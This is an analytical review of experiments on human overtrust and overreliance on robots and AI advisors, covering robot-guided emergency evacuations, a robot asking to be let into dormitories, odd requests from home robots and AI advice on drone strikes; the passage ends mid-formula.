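# Human Overtrust in Robots and Automated Advisors: Experiments, Field Evidence and Signals of Limits

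## What is overtrust, and how is it measured?

*Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) describes a staged fire in which people left a meeting room, found smoke in the hallway and met a robot that pointed them away from the way they had come in. Most followed the robot or stood by it instead of going where an emergency exit sign pointed.

Overtrust, which means thinking better of a machine than its abilities justify, is one explanation of such behaviour. The idea comes from research on autopilots and factory automation in the 1990s, and roboticists later adopted it. Since about 2020, computer scientists have run many experiments on people who make decisions with advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) model, and the same questions now arise with chatbots. These fields share terms but sometimes use them differently, so this section defines them first.

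### Trust is a belief, reliance is an act

The experimenters saw reliance in the hallway. Reliance is the observable act of following or using a system's output, whatever the person believes about it. Trust is a person's belief or attitude that a system will act in a way that protects their interests when they are at risk. The most common definition in automation research, from Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the person is vulnerable and the outcome uncertain. Wagner and colleagues prefer "belief" to "attitude" because "belief" already has a settled use in game theory and they wanted a definition that a robot's software could apply.

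Lee and See treat trust as an attitude shaped by beliefs about a machine. This attitude shapes an intention, which leads to an act if circumstances allow. Other factors also affect what people do. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may doubt it but use it anyway because the workload is heavy. Someone in the smoky hallway may have followed the robot because they believed it could guide them out, because they didn't notice the exit sign, or because they assumed the whole thing was an exercise. Only the first of these reasons is clearly trust.

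Wagner and colleagues also argue that a situation calls for trust only if the person has two options, one whose result depends on the robot and one whose result does not. Good guidance must be worth more than the independent option, which must be worth more than bad guidance, and the person must think good guidance likely enough. When 128 online readers judged short stories written to meet or break these conditions, their answers agreed with the framework 93% of the time for stories that met them but only 66% for stories that did not, so readers used the word "trust" more loosely than the framework does. The framework also implies that a person who never noticed the other exit had no choice to make, and so arguably did not trust the robot, let alone overtrust it.

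### Overtrust as misjudged risk

Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do, because the person underestimates the chance of failure, the loss it would cause, or both. This follows a definition that Wagner, Borenstein and Howard gave in 2018 and that Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, in *Overtrusting robots*, adopt in their research agenda for the field. At its centre is a person who "misunderstands the risk associated with an action". Risk here has its standard meaning in decision theory:

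risk = sum of (loss × probability), taken over the ways things can go wrong

Suppose a robot's failure would cause a person a loss of 100, in whatever unit suits the case. The chance of failure is 20%, so the true risk is 100 × 0.20 = 20. If the person thinks the chance is 1%, they perceive a risk of 100 × 0.01 = 1. If they get the chance right but expect a loss of only 10, they perceive a risk of 2. If they make both mistakes, they perceive a risk of 0.1. In the framework of Wagner and colleagues, the person then compares the perceived risk with the amount they are willing to bear. Someone willing to accept a risk of 5 would follow the robot in all three cases, but would refuse if they knew the true risk.

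Overreliance means following a system's output when the person would have done better not to. Overtrust and overreliance often occur together, but either can occur alone. Someone who badly underestimates the danger of following a robot overtrusts it, but is still right to follow it if the true risk is 20 and the only other way out of the building carries a risk of 30. A clerk who distrusts a piece of software but follows it because a manager insists may overrely on it without overtrusting it.

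Calibrated trust, the opposite of misjudged trust, matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can fail on snow, where experienced photographers override it. A photographer whose trust was correct on average would still spoil the snow pictures. Calibrated trust is a property of the person, whereas calibration and resolution describe the system's confidence. That confidence is calibrated if, for example, the answers the system gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The resolution of that confidence is how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

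Overreliance can arise through automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other available information that contradicts it. For example, a doctor might use software that marks suspicious spots on X-rays. Treating a harmless spot because the software marked it is a commission error, which means acting on wrong automated advice. Overlooking a tumour because the software left it unmarked is an omission error, which means failing to act because the system gave no prompt. Overreliance can also arise through complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than its actual reliability warrants. Aroyo and colleagues instead use "automation bias" for the belief that technology is more capable than it is, which is close to overtrust itself. They consider overtrust more active than complacency because the person assumes an ability that the machine lacks.

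### What the usual measures count

The simplest measure is the share of people who follow the advice or, over a series of decisions, the share of decisions that match it. This measure doesn't account for whether the advice was right, and it includes people who would have made the same choice unaided. To exclude those people, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI, given that their own answer was different.

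A second common measure is the share of wrong advice that people accept. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found it in 13 of the 22 experimental papers they reviewed, usually under the name "over-reliance". A person who rejects all advice gets a perfect score on this measure, so researchers also need the share of right advice that people accept. Together, the two figures describe appropriate reliance, which means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

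To find out whether advice changed people's minds, experimenters ask for an answer, show the advice and ask again. Twenty of the 22 papers did this. A switch from a right answer to a wrong one is the clearest sign that advice did harm. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives a formula for *relative self-reliance*, among other measures. Of the cases where the person began right and the advice was wrong, this is the share in which the person's final answer was right, so each switch to a wrong answer lowers it. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switched to the right answer.

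The drawback of this procedure is that it makes everyone form an answer before seeing the advice. Complacent people may never do so outside the laboratory, and people escaping a fire don't write down a preferred route before looking at the robot. It is unclear how much this matters. In an experiment on predicting re-arrest, which Guo and colleagues reanalysed, Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered first and people who saw the advice straight away.

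Self-reported trust ratings are easy to collect but predict behavior poorly. In an online maze experiment by Wagner and colleagues, people could earn a bonus for exiting quickly and could choose to have a robot guide them. After bad guidance they tended to report less trust, yet many kept following the robot in the next round, and some explained that it was better than no guidance. Overtrust requires a belief about the system, and ratings provide evidence of that belief, but showing that it is too high also requires comparing it with what the system can actually do.

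All four measures suit a system that gives one answer, which a person accepts or rejects. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that conversation with a chatbot doesn't work this way. A user may accept the argument in a reply but reject its recommendation, or keep two sentences out of ten, and early suggestions may influence everything the user writes later. Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how far a user's draft moves towards the chatbot's text and whether users click through to check sources. Personal advice may have no correct answer to score against.

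### Why accepting wrong advice can be reasonable

Take 100 yes-or-no questions. An advisor is right on 90 of them and a person alone on 60. Always following the advisor gives 90 right answers. Following only when the advisor is right, and otherwise using one's own judgement, gives more: the person is right on 6 of the remaining 10, for a total of 96. (This assumes that the questions the advisor gets wrong are no harder for the person than the rest. If the person could manage only 2 of those 10, the total would be 92.)

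On these figures, the person and the advisor disagree on 42 questions. The advisor is right on 36 of them and the person on 6. Both are wrong on another 4 questions, so the person answers those wrongly whether or not they follow the advice.

| Rule | Disagreements in which the person follows | Final answers that match wrong advice | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own judgement only | 0 of 42 | 4 | 60 |
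| Always follow | 42 of 42 | 10 | 90 |
| Follow in 36 disagreements picked at random | 36 of 42 | about 9 | about 86 |
| Follow only when the advisor is right | 36 of 42 | 4 | 96 |

The person who ignores the advisor does as well on wrong advice as the ideal decision-maker, but gets by far the fewest answers right overall. The person who always follows accepts every piece of wrong advice, yet comes within 6 points of the best possible result. The random rule has exactly the ideal rate of reliance, but does worse than always following because it rejects advice on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues formally separate two kinds of loss, one from following advice too often or too seldom and the other from failing to tell good advice from bad. Their method, applied to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with questions from the American law school admission test, showed that people followed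 the AI more than was ideal, but that this did little harm. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

People can do worse than if they had always followed the advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were fairly priced or overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Depending on how much of the AI's working they saw, participants accepted between 56% and 65% of the wrong advice, which looks like heavy overreliance. Yet they were right only 62% to 67% of the time, when following every recommendation would have made them right 75% of the time. They overrode wrong advice 39% of the time and right advice 28% of the time, so they had some ability to tell the two apart, but not enough to make up for the good advice they rejected.

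Accepting some wrong advice therefore does not prove overtrust. Fok and Weld give the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI on a rare occasion when it is wrong, the choice looks bad only in hindsight. Fok and Weld would judge reliance by whether the AI could be *expected* to do better than the person, given what the person knew.

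Following wrong advice is therefore overreliance if the person could have told it from correct advice, or had evidence that the advisor was unreliable. Sometimes the case itself allows the person to tell, as when an exit sign contradicts the robot or an answer is quick to check. Fok and Weld calculate that a person who is right 80% of the time gains even from an advisor that is right only 10% of the time, reaching 82%, provided the person can recognise its correct answers. Evidence of unreliability comes from a track record, which requires ground-truth feedback, meaning that the person is told the correct answer after a decision. If the advisor in the earlier example were right on only 50 questions and the person had seen this, always following it would be overreliance by any standard, because it would give 50 right answers where the person's own judgement gives 60.

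The example also treats all mistakes as equally bad, but in a fire some are worse than others. Always following the advisor leads to a mistake in 6 of the 42 disagreements, and never following it leads to a mistake in 36. So if a mistake made by following does more than six times as much harm as one made by refusing, a person who cannot tell when the advisor is wrong should ignore it, despite its high accuracy.

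The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject automated advice that is better than their own judgement, often after seeing it err. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in 2015, but the behaviour is older. Lee and See cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' benefit. In the 100-question example, algorithm aversion also leads to more wrong answers than overtrust does. A person who gives up on the advisor after seeing a few of its failures drops from 90 right answers to 60, whereas one who always follows it falls only 6 short of the ideal. A warning that makes people more suspicious of every recommendation can therefore reduce the amount of wrong advice they accept yet make their decisions worse overall.

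## Do people follow a faulty robot in an emergency?

Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after seeing it get lost, as part of a four-year programme at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) on robots that guide people out of buildings. In their online simulations, one failure put many people off the robot, as algorithm aversion would predict. But in the staged fire described earlier, which took place in a real building, everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, including those it had just led astray.

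### Mazes on a screen

*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) reports the programme's maze studies in full. Participants were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They used the arrow keys to move through a maze of office corridors, shown in first person. Before the first maze, they chose whether to have a robot guide them. Afterwards they answered questions about trust, then chose again for a second maze. The robot either went straight to the exit, wandered for about 90 seconds before finding it, or led the person to a corner with no exit in sight and stopped.

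Robinette and colleagues used some trial and error to find failures that people would recognise. In pilot runs, one robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes. Another kept running into a wall just short of the exit, and participants didn't realise that anything had gone wrong. The researchers dropped these versions, so their results describe what people do after a fairly obvious failure.

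In the first experiment, the bonus maze mentioned earlier, 106 people could earn an extra $1 for getting out within 30 seconds. The bonus then shrank to zero by 90 seconds. Participants read beforehand that people typically earned about $1 with a good robot, nothing with a bad one and 50 cents with no robot. In the first maze, 85% chose the robot. Of the 60 who then got a bad guide, 18 (30%) did not choose it again. Of the 30 who got a good guide, 5 (17%) also gave it up, mostly because they wanted to try the maze themselves. This 13-point difference could be chance. But the trust people reported fell by about half after bad guidance and hardly at all after good guidance.

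Based on the figures participants had read, going alone was the better choice for anyone who expected the robot to fail again. Of the 42 who stayed with it, 15 said they were curious, which was the most common reason. Nine wrote that the robot did better than they would have alone, and six hoped it would improve. Only about half of all participants ranked money as their main motive, so the bonus was a weak substitute for danger.

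In the second experiment, 129 participants were told to act as they would in a real emergency, and that they would survive only if they found the exit before a 60-second countdown ended. Fewer people than in the first experiment, 70%, chose the robot at the start, and many of those who refused wrote that they didn't want to put their life in the hands of a machine. About half of those who followed the robot stopped using it after a bad first round, compared with only 1 in 30 after a good one. Whether the robot had wandered or had stopped in the wrong place made no clear difference in either experiment.

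Robinette and colleagues conclude that small sums of money are a poor way to study trust under high risk. They may well be right, but the two experiments differed in more than their stories. The survival version used a different-looking robot, with waving arms and emergency signs. Its deadline also changed the consequences of failure. A robot that needs 90 seconds to find the exit still gets a participant seeking a bonus out of the maze, but too late to earn the money. In a 60-second survival round, the same robot never reaches the exit and the participant "dies". This difference may explain some of the larger fall in following in the survival version. Curiosity also remained the most common reason for staying with a bad robot, given by 13 of 31 people, and it is hard to imagine people doing so for that reason in a real fire.

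### A simulated office

In the mazes, the robot failed at the same task people then needed it to do again. The next simulation separated the failure from the emergency. A robot met each participant at the entrance of a virtual office building and led them to a meeting room, either directly or by a needless detour. After the participant filled in a short survey, an emergency began, and the robot returned and offered to guide them to an exit. Wagner's lecture slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, give the number of participants as 114.

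Wagner and colleagues report that the detour made people much less likely to follow the robot and greatly lowered their stated trust. Well-timed apologies and promises from the robot won some people back. People at a screen thus applied what they had learned on an everyday errand to an emergency, and the team expected people in a real corridor to do the same.

### The staged fire

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Robinette, Howard, Wagner and two colleagues, reports an experiment that tested whether people would follow a faulty robot in an emergency. The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, and paid them $10 each. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the volunteers did not know the experiment's true purpose and expected to follow a robot to a conference room, where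 they would complete a survey and read an article. The researchers also said they were testing how well the robot could guide people to a room, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*

The robot was brightly coloured and labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, and a hidden researcher steered it. For 13 participants it drove straight to the conference room, and for another 13 it first went into the wrong room and circled there twice. The participants then did their survey and reading behind a closed door. Meanwhile, the team used artificial smoke to fill the hallway the participants had come through, which set off a smoke alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs. Its white arms pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the doorway with exit signs that they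 had used earlier.

All 26 people followed the robot. Only 13 of them had seen its earlier mistake, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of that mistake. If each person had an 80% chance of following a robot that had got lost, all 13 would still follow it in about 1 in 18 such experiments. An effect as large as the one in the survival mazes would have been much harder to miss. If half of the people who saw the mistake had been inclined to refuse, the chance of all 13 following would have been about 1 in 8,000.

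The robot's advice was not bad, since the building had an exit at the back and the smoke was in the hallway people already knew. But its performance a few minutes earlier should have troubled them. By the standard set out above, following it counts as overreliance only if that performance was good evidence that it would fail again. One can argue about how well a wrong turn on the way to a meeting predicts a mistake about a fire exit.

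The researchers then tried stronger failures on the remaining 16 volunteers, in three exploratory variants.

- **Robot declared broken.** The robot stopped moving on the way to the room, and an experimenter told the participant that it had broken down. Wagner's slides give no group size for this variant, but the other groups leave five people for it.
- **Immobile robot.** Five people took part in a variant that the slides call "immobilized robot".
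- **Dark room.** For six people, the robot pointed during the emergency to a darkened room that furniture blocked and that had no visible exit.

In the dark-room variant, most of the six people (at least four) still did not leave the way they had come in, and some went towards the dark room.

Published totals for the experiment differ because some accounts give only the main study (26 out of 26), while others include the exploratory runs (27 out of 29 plus 13 out of 13).

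| What the participant had seen | People | Followed or stood by the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Good guidance to the room | 13 | 13 |
| Roundabout guidance to the room | 13 | 13 |
| One of the three exploratory variants | 16 | 14 |
| Any failure (roundabout guidance or a variant) | 29 | 27 |
| All participants | 42 | 40 |

The two people who went their own way must therefore have come from the exploratory variants. "Followed or stood by" also covers two different acts. Someone who waits next to a robot in a smoky building hasn't taken its advice and may be waiting for it to make sense, though in a real fire the delay could kill them.

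According to the 2016 paper, only an error during the emergency itself stopped anyone from following the robot. The paper concludes that such robots must either work perfectly or show clearly when they are malfunctioning. Its exploratory runs cast some doubt on the second option, because people still followed the robot after an experimenter told them plainly that it had broken down. Perhaps a robot that lights up and points again looks repaired. A warning given on the way to a meeting may also be too early to help in a fire ten minutes later.

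### Why did they follow?

Since nobody in the main experiment refused, the researchers could not compare people who followed the robot with people who didn't. All the evidence on why people followed it comes from the participants' answers afterwards and from the handful of exploratory runs.

The researchers suggested that the robot became an "authority figure" under time pressure. Wagner and colleagues cite earlier research in which people in emergencies grew passive and accepted most instructions. A glowing robot labelled "Emergency", standing where people would expect one, is a plausible source of instructions. But the experiment had no version with an unlabelled robot, or with a calm request to leave the building, so it can't show that authority or time pressure made people follow the robot. The result with the dark room suggests that their deference had limits, because participants began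 to question the robot once its directions were plainly odd.

A simpler possibility is that people saw only one way to go. Few noticed the exit sign, and most concentrated on the robot, partly because of its design. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner (2021) says the team compared several designs and chose one with two arms because people understood its directions best. A robot designed to be noticed in a smoky corridor will tend to draw attention away from a sign on the wall. Yet every participant knew of another way out, the door they had come in through about fifteen minutes earlier. People usually leave a building by the door they entered, and the unnoticed sign doesn't explain why participants followed the robot instead.

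Participants may have thought the earlier mistake was irrelevant. Most said they had noticed it, but they might reasonably have thought that a robot labelled as an emergency guide was poor at finding meeting rooms and good at finding exits, or that its builders had at least given it the right map for a fire. The 2016 paper calls it "concerning" that people still believed in the robot's stated purpose after seeing it fail at a related task. The simulated-office result counts against this explanation, because the robot made the same kind of mistake there and people did trust it less afterwards.

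Participants may have followed the robot because they never felt at risk, which is the most serious challenge to the headline result. Several said they took the fire to be part of the experiment. Others saw and smelled the smoke but did not think they were in immediate danger. Their realism scores were low, although their confusion scores changed noticeably. They may also have followed out of politeness, or because they thought they had to in order to finish the study, according to the 2016 paper. Someone who correctly believes the building is safe sees almost no risk whatever the robot does, so following it is not a sign of overtrust.

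Wagner and colleagues respond that people followed the robot whether or not they found the scene realistic. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because when nearly everyone follows, there are too few non-followers to show whether belief made a difference. People may have followed out of fear if they felt in danger and out of politeness if they felt safe.

The answers to the trust questions are also weak evidence that people followed the robot because they trusted it. When asked whether they trusted the robot, 81% of participants indicated that following it meant that they did. Wagner and colleagues interpret this as reasoning after the fact, in which people look at what they have just done and adopt a belief that fits it. This seems right, because the maze survey had asked participants to respond to the statement "My decision to use the robot shows that I trusted the robot", which invites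 people to treat the act as proof of the belief.

### Why the simulations gave a different answer

Georgia Tech Research Institute's account attributes the difference to the earlier participants not having been in a realistic emergency. It suggests that stress makes people focus on the most obvious route and keeps them from considering the robot's record. This is reasonable, but it doesn't fit well with participants who called the scene unrealistic and felt no immediate danger. Their confusion did change, however, and that may be enough to narrow attention without fear.

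How the experiments posed the choice probably mattered too. In the maze studies, a screen asked people whether they wanted the robot, right after telling them how others had fared with a good robot, a bad robot and no robot. In the simulated office, the robot asked whether they wanted its help. Both set-ups prompt people to think about the robot's performance. In the smoky hallway, nobody asked participants anything. They opened a door and found a robot already pointing, so they could follow it without making a decision but had to decide to walk past it towards the smoke.

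The robot's physical presence may also have mattered. Robinette and colleagues noticed that their maze results disagreed with other researchers' experiments, in which people carried out unusual requests from real robots in real rooms. The participants' circumstances may have mattered too, since the online participants worked alone at home for a couple of dollars, whereas the students had agreed in person to help with a robot study and had an experimenter somewhere in the building. The staged fire changed all of these things at once, so we can't tell which one removed the effect of the earlier mistake.

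Wagner wrote in 2021 that physical experiments meant to confirm the laboratory's simulations had produced "mixed results". He explained that there are few such experiments because a convincing fake emergency might make participants panic, while an unconvincing one produces data of doubtful value. At a university, word that the fire is fake also spreads quickly, so a team has to test all the participants within a few days and nights.

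### Leading, pointing and crowds

Wagner's laboratory, by then at Pennsylvania State University, later studied what makes people follow a guide robot. In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner tested 480 people in another online office. As before, a robot took the participant to a meeting room, either directly or after driving a figure of eight around an office. When the emergency began, participants had 40 seconds to get out. For half of them, one robot led the way to the exit, a method called shepherding. For the other half, stationary robots at the junctions each pointed to the next, a method called a handoff. Half of the participants also saw a crowd of human figures running the opposite way. The robots gestured but did not speak.

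This is the share of participants who followed the robot, with about 60 people in each condition:

| Robot's method | Earlier mistake? | No crowd | Crowd going the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads the person | No | 75% | 45% |
| Leads the person | Yes | 60% | 12% |
| Points from fixed places | No | 27% | 2% |
| Points from fixed places | Yes | 19% | 3% |

Robots that led people to an exit were far more effective than robots that pointed to one. When the robots pointed and there was also a crowd, close to nine in ten people ran with the crowd. This was not a mistake, because the exits were equally far away, neither was visible from where participants started, and participants could not check the advice of either the robots or the crowd.

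The robot's earlier mistake had a larger effect when participants had other people to follow. Without a crowd, the share who followed a leading robot was 15 percentage points lower if it had got lost earlier, a gap that could be due to chance with groups of this size. With a crowd, the share was 33 points lower. This fits the comments from the maze, where people stayed with a bad robot because they thought it better than nothing, and the staged fire, where each participant faced the smoke with nobody else to watch. People may give little weight to a robot's bad record unless they have something else to follow. Here, too, participants showed their choice by moving, with no screen asking them to accept or decline the robot, and without a crowd the mistake had a much smaller effect than in the survival maze.

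Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, found that more people went against the crowd when the robot explained its directions. Wagner (2021) recommends that evacuation robots act with authority, using beacon lights and forceful gestures, because people so often ignore alarms. He also insists that nobody should deploy an untested robot on the grounds that it is better than nothing. Testing matters because the same features that persuade people to follow a robot out of a building would also lead them to a blocked exit if the robot were wrong.

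### Physical and virtual-reality repeats

Seven years after the staged fire, the laboratory published a larger physical experiment, *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023). The researchers set off a smoke alarm while 112 people were taking part in what they thought was a different study. A robot offered to lead them to a distant and less familiar exit, and overall 95% followed it.

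*Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper, describes one condition in detail. Fourteen people, aged 20 to 65, took part one at a time for $50 each. A remote-controlled robot led each person to a cubicle and gestured for them to sit. Four minutes later the alarms sounded, and the robot turned towards the door and pointed the way with its arms. Both exits had signs, and the researchers gave participants no reason to prefer either. Twelve of the 14 followed the robot to the farther exit. This result addresses the concern that people in the 2016 study were only avoiding a smoky hallway.

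These results support half of the original finding, that people will readily follow a physical robot to an exit they don't know. They do so far more often than the simulations suggested. In Nayyar and Wagner's online office simulation, 75% of participants followed a leading robot when it had made no earlier errors and there was no competing crowd, and 27% followed pointing robots. The physical experiment also included a multi-robot approach, and since 95% of participants followed overall, few can have ignored it.

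The other half of the finding, that a robot's earlier failure makes no difference, still rests on the 2016 experiment. The 2023 work mainly compared people alone with people in groups, and one robot with several. The robot in the 14-person condition made no mistake on the way to the cubicle. No team, at Penn State or elsewhere, appears to have repeated the comparison of a good and a faulty robot in a physical staged emergency. Independent evidence is scarce. In 2021, Wagner knew of only one physical evacuation experiment with human subjects outside his own research, and in that one the robot got about 12% of evacuees to follow it. Following rates near 100% therefore do not hold for robot-guided evacuations in general.

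Researchers have since tried virtual reality as a compromise. A headset can surround a person with fire and sirens without putting anyone in danger, and it feels less like a video game than a maze in a web browser does. In *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues built a virtual-reality testbed for life-or-death emergencies. In *Robot Guided Emergency Evacuation from a Simulated Space Station*, a free-flying robot guides people to an escape module aboard a virtual International Space Station.

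*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* reports a test of whether people in a headset behave as they would in a physical building. The researchers fixed their plan in advance (preregistration), then rebuilt an earlier physical evacuation experiment in virtual reality, with the same reading task, fire alarm and robot leading to a distant exit. People's choice of exit, the time they took and their trust in the robot closely matched the physical results. This suggests that the online studies went wrong because of the flat screen, the prompts or the participants, not simply because the building was virtual. It doesn't yet explain the disagreement over faulty robots, because the match didn't cover how people respond to a guide that has already failed. Running the 2016 experiment in a headset, with a robot that first gets lost on the way to the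 meeting room, would be an inexpensive way to test this.

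## Do people obey odd or risky requests from robots?

People in the staged fire had a reason to follow the robot, since they wanted to get out. In the experiments below, a robot asks people to do something that doesn't obviously benefit them, such as opening a locked building or pouring juice on a plant, or it contradicts what they have just seen. Many people go along with the robot, though how many depends heavily on the request. It is less certain that they do so because they trust it.

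### A robot at a dormitory door

In March 2016 a small wheeled robot stood outside two student dormitories at Harvard University and asked people who came to the door, "Would you let me in?" A hidden operator drove it and chose its phrases. The doors open only with a card, and nearby signs discourage residents from letting others follow them in. Less than a week earlier, students had received an email warning about thieves who got in this way. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) reports 72 trials with 108 people, 47 of them alone and the rest in groups of two to five. The researchers left out anyone who had already heard about the study.

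In some trials, the robot stood inside and asked people to let it out. In other trials, it carried a box of cookies under the logo of an invented company, Robot Grub, and added that it was making a delivery.

| Robot's request | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot asks to leave | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| Plain robot asks to enter | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
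| Robot with cookies asks to enter | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

These samples are very small. A result of 3 out of 16 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 46%, and 4 out of 10 with a rate from about 12% to 74%. Booth and colleagues expected security worries to make people less willing to let the robot in than out. They found no statistically significant difference, but an experiment with 26 individuals could easily miss a real one, so it doesn't support their conclusion that people were "as likely" to do either. Two other differences are too large to be explained by chance. Groups admitted the plain robot far more often than individuals did, and the cookies raised the share of individuals who admitted it from 19% to 76%.

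Many people who met the plain robot at the entrance said they couldn't tell what it was for. Nobody said this when the robot carried cookies, and almost everyone then thought it was making a delivery. This suggests that lone students turned the plain robot away largely because its purpose was unclear, and an attacker could remove that doubt by having the robot carry cookies. The reason groups were so willing to let it in is less clear. Booth and colleagues suggest that being with others reassured people or led them to keep their doubts to themselves, but groups also laughed and talked about how cool the robot was. One group asked the robot whether it had a card to swipe, then let it in when it only repeated its request.

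In 15 trials, someone mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of them (7 of 8 individuals and 6 of 7 groups) people helped it anyway. When nobody mentioned a bomb, people helped in 29 of 57 trials. Booth and colleagues didn't think the participants who mentioned a bomb were joking, and suggested that each may have assumed someone else would deal with the danger.

The interview questions may explain the difference. The researchers asked people who had helped what concerns or hesitations they had, but asked people who had refused why they hadn't let the robot through. Helpers were therefore prompted to list their fears, while refusers could answer that the robot looked weird. This gave helpers more opportunity to mention a bomb, and some may not have thought of one until the interview. The difference was also not statistically significant (p = 0.078).

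The experiment didn't test how people respond to a human asking to come in, so it can't show that robots are especially persuasive. Humans may well be more persuasive. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report from around 1999 in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts.

### Odd requests in a home and a library

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) tested whether a robot's mistakes make people less willing to follow its strange requests. Forty people came one at a time to a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research. They acted out a visit to a friend for lunch, but the friend was out and had left a robot assistant. The robot worked properly for some participants, but for others it carried out the wrong command and sometimes drove in the wrong direction.

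The robot then asked participants to throw away the friend's unopened letters, to pour orange juice into a plant, to pick up the friend's laptop and look up a recipe, and to log in with a password it gave them. Of the 40 participants, 27 poured the juice (Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022, *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot*).

Participants who had met the faulty robot rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they did not clearly comply less often. People in the staged fire had also noticed the robot's mistakes and gone along anyway. Compliance did depend on the type of request, including whether participants could undo its effects. With only 40 participants, though, the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect of the robot's mistakes. For example, if each version of the robot had 20 participants, and 16 poured the juice for the good robot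 but only 11 for the faulty one, the gap of 25 percentage points would not be statistically significant.

Washburn and colleagues ran an experiment in a library at the University of Nevada, Reno, where they asked students to help test a delivery robot by following it and dropping off a package at each of three stops. One stop was outside a common room that looked private. When the package had no label, 9 of 11 individuals left it on the floor outside, while both groups of friends took it into the room. When the package was labeled with an office worker's name, 5 of 7 individuals and all five groups went in. As at the dormitory, people complied more readily when they knew the purpose or were in a group.

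In a study by Washburn and colleagues, the last stop on one route was an emergency exit with a sign warning that an alarm would sound. Nobody opened it, even when the robot waited there for a minute. The researchers conclude that people did not overtrust the robot, but it had only beeped, and participants weren't sure what they were meant to do. In a separate test, people didn't realise they were meant to open an ordinary door until the robot asked aloud. When it nudged the emergency exit, all three people who saw this thought it had broken down. So the result is weak evidence about whether people would refuse a clear request to set off an alarm.

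A second route ended beside a similar emergency exit. When the researchers asked afterwards, 6 of 14 individuals or groups said they had noticed the exit when the robot used only sounds, and none of 6 said so when it also spoke. The difference could be chance, but it fits the suspicion that an engaging robot in a smoky hallway draws attention away from an exit sign.

### Reversing a decision to kill

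*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used far larger samples and much graver imagined stakes. In two preregistered experiments, 135 students in a laboratory and 423 people online played the part of someone deciding on drone strikes. The researchers showed them pictures of children and of the destruction a strike causes, and told them that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths.

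Each of the 12 rounds went as follows.

1. Eight aerial photographs appeared for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilians.
2. One of the photographs came back without its symbol. The participant said which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
3. A robot gave its own view. It agreed in half of the rounds and disagreed in the other half, regardless of the truth.
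4. The participant answered again, rated their confidence again and then fired a missile or withdrew.

The robot had introduced itself as fallible and told participants that the decision was theirs. Nobody learned during the task whether an answer was right.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
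| Answers kept after the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Final answers that were right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Decisions about the missile changed about as often. UC Merced's press release *Study* (2024) reports that two-thirds of people let a robot change their minds, but the paper's figure is the share of decisions that changed. The accuracy losses of 18 and 24 points cover only the rounds where the robot disagreed. Over all 12 rounds, the loss was about half as large.

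Were people wrong to listen? Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have inferred that the robot was faulty from how often it disagreed. In principle this works. If a person is right with probability *a* and the robot with probability *r*, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

*ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)

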